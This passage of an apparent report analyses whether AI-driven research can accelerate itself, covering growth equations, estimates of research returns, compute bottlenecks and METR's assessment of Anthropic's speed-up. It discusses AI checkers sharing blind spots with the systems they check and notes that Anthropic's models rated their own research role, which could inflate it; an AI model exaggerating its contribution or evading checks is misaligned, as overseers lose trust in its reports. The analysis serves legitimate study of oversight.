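Catalini and colleagues object to relying on machines to check other machines, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI system that did the work. Both would then make the same mistake, and the firm would gain false confidence. They argue this point rather than measure it, but a calculation shows why it matters.

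Adding more checkers hardly reduces errors if they all share the same blind spot. Suppose an AI system gets 10 per cent of its results wrong, and each checker misses one mistake in ten. If the checkers' lapses are independent, 1 per cent of all results are still wrong after one check and 0.01 per cent after three. But if half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that the system and every checker share, 5.5 per cent of results are still wrong after one check and just over 5 per cent after three.

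Lean's users reduced this risk by using checkers that work differently from the AI system and from each other. Mint reports that two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers examined an exported copy of Alpöge's proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

AI reviewers offer less protection because they judge work more as a person would, without fixed rules for what counts as correct. Still, in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The company that He and colleagues studied moved most of its checking to AI without a sudden fall in quality. But neither study measured how many serious faults an AI reviewer misses, or how often it misses the same ones as the system that wrote the code.

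An AI system's work needs checking even when the system is confident in it. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of the answers were probably correct, but experts found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about.

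Two AI systems can also disagree. When Lee asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results in OpenAI's October release, ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination". At least one of the systems was wrong, and without a formal proof, a person would have to find out which.

All the checkers of the Riemann proof relied on the same formal statement, so if it had been wrong, they could all have certified the wrong theorem. In this case, mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove and had a short, well-tested way to write it down. Programmers can use the same method for exact requirements, such as a rule that a program must never pay the same invoice twice. But most software has no complete statement of what its users want. Even the million checks in Bun's tests missed the mistake that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store.

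## Whether AI-driven research can sustain its own acceleration

When better AI systems speed up AI research, the feedback loop leads to explosive progress only if research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further advances. Economists have a standard equation for how these two effects combine.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Let L stand for research effort. The usual model is

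increase in A per unit of time = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth slows as A rises.

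If AI does all the research, L is no longer fixed. More copies of a more efficient system can run on the same computers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if r, defined as λ/β, is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

If λ is 1 and β is 2/3, then r is 1.5, and each tenfold gain in A multiplies the growth rate by the cube root of ten, or about 2.2. The table shows how long each tenfold gain takes if λ is 1 and the starting growth rate, held constant, would produce one every 12 months.

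| Gain in A | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 8.4 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| From 10 to 100 | 3.9 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 1.8 months | 12 months | 84 months |

When r is 1.5, growth is hyperbolic, and under the equation, infinitely many further gains would occur within the next month and a half. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because AI progress will reach physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

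Under the same equation, research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. When growth is steady, L^λ and A^β must rise at the same rate, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by that of L. In the figures from Bloom and his co-authors, the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, which makes r about 5 even though chip research became much harder.

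### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1. The highest estimate is for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, made by other researchers.

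Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate some work. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends more on whether r is above 1 than on the exact value of λ.

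The estimates may be too high because they come from years in which computing power also grew rapidly, and some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. On fixed hardware, r might be lower. But the estimates also leave out progress that could raise r, such as better training after a model's initial run and better software for using tools. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which could bias r in either direction.

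Another uncertainty is whether L grows in proportion to A. It does if all progress makes the same system cheaper to run. If progress instead produces a more capable system, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers that system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### When one input is scarce

Labour is the equation's only input to research. Researchers also need computers for experiments, and AI systems may be unable to do some of the work. How much a scarce input matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a firm that minimises its costs uses σ per cent more computing power per worker.

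Suppose two inputs matter equally at the start and one becomes a hundred times more plentiful. If σ is 2, output rises about 30-fold, because the plentiful input replaces much of the scarce one. If σ is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and it can't more than double however much the plentiful input grows.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to automation across the economy. As Tadepalli describes their argument, rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks lag behind, so they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

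*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem inside AI research. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the computing power that process needs by a factor of a hundred nearly doubles overall efficiency but leaves little room for further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely, since AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

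### Whether computing power is the scarce input

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for research labour and computing power. They assumed that an AI system could replace a human researcher perfectly and that hardware stayed fixed. Under these assumptions, if σ is above 1, acceleration still requires only that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, the benefit of extra labour shrinks by a fraction equal to the weight of computing power in research. In the example with r at 1.5, acceleration would fail if that weight were a third or more.

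If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find as A rose. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because if it were true, a constant number of human researchers could have produced the same acceleration without AI.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power, at 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rises about sixfold. By this estimate, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computers.

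Their other specification measures how many experiments a firm can run on models close in size to its best one. A firm with ten times the computing power can run no more of these experiments if its best model also takes ten times as much computing power to train. Computing became cheaper, but models grew so much that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. With this adjustment, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

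More efficient algorithms do not remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for training and for experiments in the same proportion. Researchers could get around it by learning more from small experiments, and they already use much smaller runs to predict some large-scale results. But the bottleneck will remain unless those predictions become more accurate.

The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing at every firm, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over time, the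 second result could be badly wrong. Whitfill and Wu needed to observe the number of large experiments, but by fixing the ratio they in effect assumed that this number never changed.

### Data and time

Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly replaced internet text with problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, feedback often has to come from slow or expensive experiments.

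Cunningham and colleagues add that the definition of an algorithm matters. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. Filtering out poor text may produce a one-time gain, but AI systems might be able to keep designing new training problems.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a company cannot use the model in research until training is finished. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord found that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time needed to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve A by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, A has risen 1,024-fold. Growth keeps accelerating if this pattern continues, but A remains finite on every date.

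A minimum generation time therefore prevents the infinite growth that the equation predicts, but still allows an explosion in the ordinary sense. Companies can also shorten the cycle by improving an existing model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence of the limits of this approach.

### More capable and cheaper to run

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity A with two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. He makes the distinction because the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best scientists.

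AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, a growing population of AI researchers has to wait for people to finish tasks that AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

Tadepalli measured capability using METR's estimates of the longest task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, that a model succeeds at half the time. He combined these with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test set. On his central estimate, each time the length of task a model can complete doubles, about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do is automated, so a human share of 50 per cent falls to 20 and then to 8. The table gives the most research that a fixed number of people could then support with unlimited AI labour,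 compared with what they could do alone. It uses his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Maximum research capacity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times |
| 20% | 62 times |
| 8% | 650 times |

On his central estimates, capability easily passes the test, with a return of 3.45 where 1 is enough, because the ceiling rises so quickly. Efficiency barely passes, at 1.07, having grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

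Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a range of plausible values. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of them. Capability alone was sufficient in 37 per cent, efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. By one estimate, the computing power needed to get a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another estimate, which counts only training improvements that work equally well at any scale, puts the total gain at about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9 per cent a year. If the lower figure were right for fixed hardware, AI-driven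 research would fall far short of sustaining its own acceleration.

Tadepalli's figure for capability also depends on the assumption that task length determines what AI can do. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed days of engineering but made poor choices that an expert might have questioned within minutes. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu say might be the most important input. Including it could only make acceleration harder. But the model also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than any person, and such systems could make acceleration easier.

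### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. The strength of this feedback loop is the product of three responses: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the product exceeds 1.

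The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Past models suggest that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. This calculation assumes that a 1 per cent increase in research effort produces such a gain, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to produce the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

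Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent needed for each point to produce another. Each extra point would then lead to about 0.6 of a further point, so the effect would die out. Cunningham's team concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

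The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research speeds up by less than their tasks do because it also needs computers. The survey also covered a different model, Mythos Preview, so the productivity figure and the index scores do not quite correspond.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If staff were 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the last six points would have raised productivity by about 18 per cent on average, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has the data to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its models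 beat people 50 per cent of the time in 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

Faster progress alone would not show that the loop had passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive can speed up progress while leaving that number below 1. METR's later estimate that the pace had doubled at Anthropic could therefore be correct even if the loop cannot sustain itself. A loop can also pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

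Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more computers, which help produce better models. Most of the calculations above exclude this loop by holding hardware fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show that with it included, progress could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak to cause acceleration on its own. This acceleration would be slower, because companies have to build the hardware.

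### The sceptics and their critics

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects friction to weaken the self-improvement loop. He disputes three assumptions: that models can keep improving themselves without outside help, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the process loses no efficiency as it continues. He expects adding agents and computing power to increase repetition and waste.

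Lambert's main example is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. Developers have to balance many goals at once. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. This is an experienced developer's estimate, and he gives no measurement for it, but it fits what Kirgis and colleagues found.

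Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential, but how it looks depends on the scale, as with chess ratings. His forecast could be right on the Epoch index even if algorithms kept improving exponentially, by a constant percentage each year.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases his comparison on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. With their threshold of 15 per cent, Naam's range corresponds to productivity gains of 1.5 to 3 per cent a point. Over 16 points, researchers would become about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

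On that reading, much of the disagreement is about how much AI currently helps researchers. Thomas Kwa offers an intermediate figure in METR's *Notes*. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. An exact doubling would be 4.4 per cent a point, which is above Naam's range but less than a third of the threshold.

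Naam also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. The growth equation supports this as long as β is positive. If the number of researchers stopped growing, AI would have to replace the missing growth before it could accelerate progress. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

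Defenders of the explosion hypothesis mostly accept that the loop is too weak today. Chan and colleagues reply that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold and that automation is advancing quickly. They also cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. But they concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult. The evidence comes from a small group of researchers who share data and methods. Whitfill, for example, worked on the estimates of r, the study of computing bottlenecks and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

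### What the models assume about people

The estimate that progress could become ten times faster in a year and a half assumes that people have already left the research process. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also starts with AI systems that handle everything from formulating research questions to testing new models. Whitfill and Wu include human researchers in their equation but add their labour to that of AI researchers who can do the same work. If a firm has 1,000 people and the equivalent of a million AI researchers, removing all the people reduces its labour by 0.1 per cent. None of these models can test whether human capacity limits research, because they all assume that AI can replace it.

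Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could still accelerate if human labour stayed fixed, without requiring full automation. Tadepalli also fixes the number of people, but assumes that some tasks will always require them. In his model, human capacity limits technological change if the share of those tasks shrinks too slowly, but not if it shrinks fast enough, even though the share never reaches zero.

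All of these models treat people only as research labour, and none includes the time people need to inspect a new system, decide whether they want it, or stop it. Tadepalli's equations can be used to estimate roughly how requiring human involvement would affect research. Suppose a law permanently reserved a tenth of research tasks for people, including approval of each new model. If the tasks could not substitute for each other at all, research capacity could never exceed ten times what those people could do alone, as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value for substitution, the limit would be about 370 times instead of ten. Either limit would eventually end the acceleration, but people might lose the ability to follow the research long before it was reached.

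## What measurements of AI-assisted research and programming show

Models of AI-driven research depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up the people who use it. Researchers have estimated this by timing programmers, asking staff, and tracking how quickly a company's AI models improve. Their estimates range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a twelvefold gain, partly because the methods measure different things.

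### Timing programmers

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI on, so hard tasks were equally likely to fall in either group. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

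The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Instead, tasks took an average of 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, and experts on familiar code had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The trial's more lasting result is that people who had just done the work, and knew researchers were timing them, were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

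METR began a larger trial on the same question in August 2025. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers the new data, and a separate post, *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), gives the figures. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result was statistically significant.

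METR thought these figures probably understated the gain, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Random assignment works only if people are willing to work without the tool, and by early 2026 many were unwilling. Suppose AI saves 60 per cent of the time on four tasks out of ten and 5 per cent on the other six, an average of 27 per cent. If programmers hold back two of the first four, the measured average will be only about 19 per cent. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

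### Asking staff

Companies therefore rely on what their employees tell them. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers. They said they got more done with AI but could fully hand over no more than 20 per cent of their work, mainly the tedious parts.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used another staff survey to support its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence either way. The survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests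 of the model. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could automate all of it.

Self-reported gains have since become much larger. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff voted with emoji reactions, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt even large self-reported gains, but an error big enough to turn no gain into a twelvefold one seems unlikely.

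### An outside look at Anthropic

METR collected these polls for the most detailed outside study so far of AI's effect on a company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. The work took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for analysing data.

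METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and records of spending on running AI agents. They did not ask to use the unreleased models themselves, so their findings rest on Anthropic's records and on what its staff told them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and past progress depended on ever larger training runs. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15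 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### The index behind the estimate

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty. In a simple version, the share of a benchmark that a model gets right is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50 per cent. Models 10, 20 and 30 points above it get 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Equal gains in ability therefore bring smaller and smaller gains on any one benchmark, and the index avoids this problem by combining easy benchmarks with hard ones.

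The index's scale is arbitrary, and "twice as fast" on it can be a very large difference on another scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that only relative changes in slope are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, the length of task a model could complete roughly doubled with every five points. If that still holds, a rise of 15 points a year means three doublings, or tasks eight times as long, and a rise of 30 points means six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long.

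METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer models that the company had not released.

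The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis move the estimate further.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

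Much of the widest range comes from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. A model that begins to solve the hardest tasks has improved a little if those tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but a great deal if they are far harder. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data alone cannot rule out an acceleration of only 10 per cent.

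METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index shows. If its scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9, but if the true earlier rate was 14, the ratio is about 1.4. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including their models would distort the comparison and 1.9 would be more accurate.

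### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading of that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

This is a judgement, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for it. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR believed that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

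An earlier acceleration is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024, well before AI could do much research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A new training method that people invented can therefore nearly double the pace of progress.

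Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But developers changed several things within the same few months, including how much computing power models use to answer questions. This inference compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Letting a model work longer on each problem can raise its score without any improvement in how models are built, though it costs more.

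Model size could also explain part of the rise. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. The later Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the same trend, within the margin of error. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, suggests that Mythos Preview might just be a larger model that used more computing power, and that later models might return to a slower trend. The author also suspected that Anthropic tuned its models to its internal benchmarks. METR thought a lasting change of trend looked more likely given the newer unreleased models, which weakens the idea of a single jump.

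METR's figures could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated gains in models' practical usefulness. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in this conclusion. TheZvi infers that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away. That forecast requires much more certainty about bottlenecks than METR claimed.

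### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate which of them depended on the removed material, but it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. The danger he described is plausible, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it was preparing to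 sell shares to the public.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out details that could change how readers interpret it. It said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true factor could plausibly be higher, although its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

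### What the companies count

*When AI Builds Itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People may still be writing more code than before, because by Anthropic's count each contributor now merges eight times as much code a day. If Claude writes four-fifths of that code, the remaining fifth is 1.6 times what each contributor used to merge in total.

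More code does not necessarily mean more research. Suppose a programmer used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if AI made coding instant, output could only double. An eightfold rise therefore means that people now do less other work for each piece of code. They may have become more efficient, or they may be producing code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. In the discussion of Kwa's estimate of the gain to researchers, one commenter described the second possibility, saying that AI let people test more product ideas in code but that they found good ideas about as often as before.

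In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure closer to research itself, reporting that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it, which would inflate the figure if the models exaggerated their own part.

In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research Acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI Just Hit a Milestone on the Road to Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. OpenAI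 also relied on its own measurements.

Anthropic staff told METR in interviews that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that it could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. They saw signs that this would soon begin to change.

### How far people still limit the pace

A twelvefold gain for each person is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45 per cent unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. The slow 45 per cent might be people choosing experiments and judging the results, or it might be training runs that nobody can speed up, in which case hiring better judges would not help. The published figures do not distinguish between these possibilities.

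The researcher who used to skip experiments gave some direct evidence that human effort had been a limit. The company already had the ideas but lacked people with a day or two to code each one. AI removed much of that limit. It may have moved the bottleneck to choosing among a larger number of results, as Dean Ball suspected when he asked who specifies the tasks. METR's published list of possible bottlenecks covers algorithms, data and computing power for training and experiments, but not people's time for choosing and checking.

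The index is also badly suited to finding such a limit. A computer or a language model can grade its tasks, so somebody has already decided what a good answer is. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts that the acceleration is significant but finds it unclear how far it extends to more complex work. Even if human judgement were slowing progress on open-ended problems, Anthropic's scores could still improve twice as fast. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI research can speed up faster than companies add people, but weak evidence about whether human judgement still limits that research.

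Measuring the models takes human work too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. To grade a task by how long a skilled person needs, evaluators have to find such people and time them. Having three people each try 50 tasks that take a working week requires 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. If the abilities of new models double every few months, a model may be obsolete before evaluators finish testing it.

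Outsiders face a further delay because they usually see a model only when the company releases it. METR's assessment covered three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic would have made as much progress during the 11 weeks METR spent studying it as it previously made in about 21 weeks.

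## Whether users and institutions can keep pace

METR's evaluators could at least work inside Anthropic, but most people encounter a new technology later, as users, or as voters and officials who have to decide what to allow. Users who adapt slowly might hold invention back or just get its benefits late, while institutions that adapt slowly might lose their chance to direct it.

### How long adoption takes

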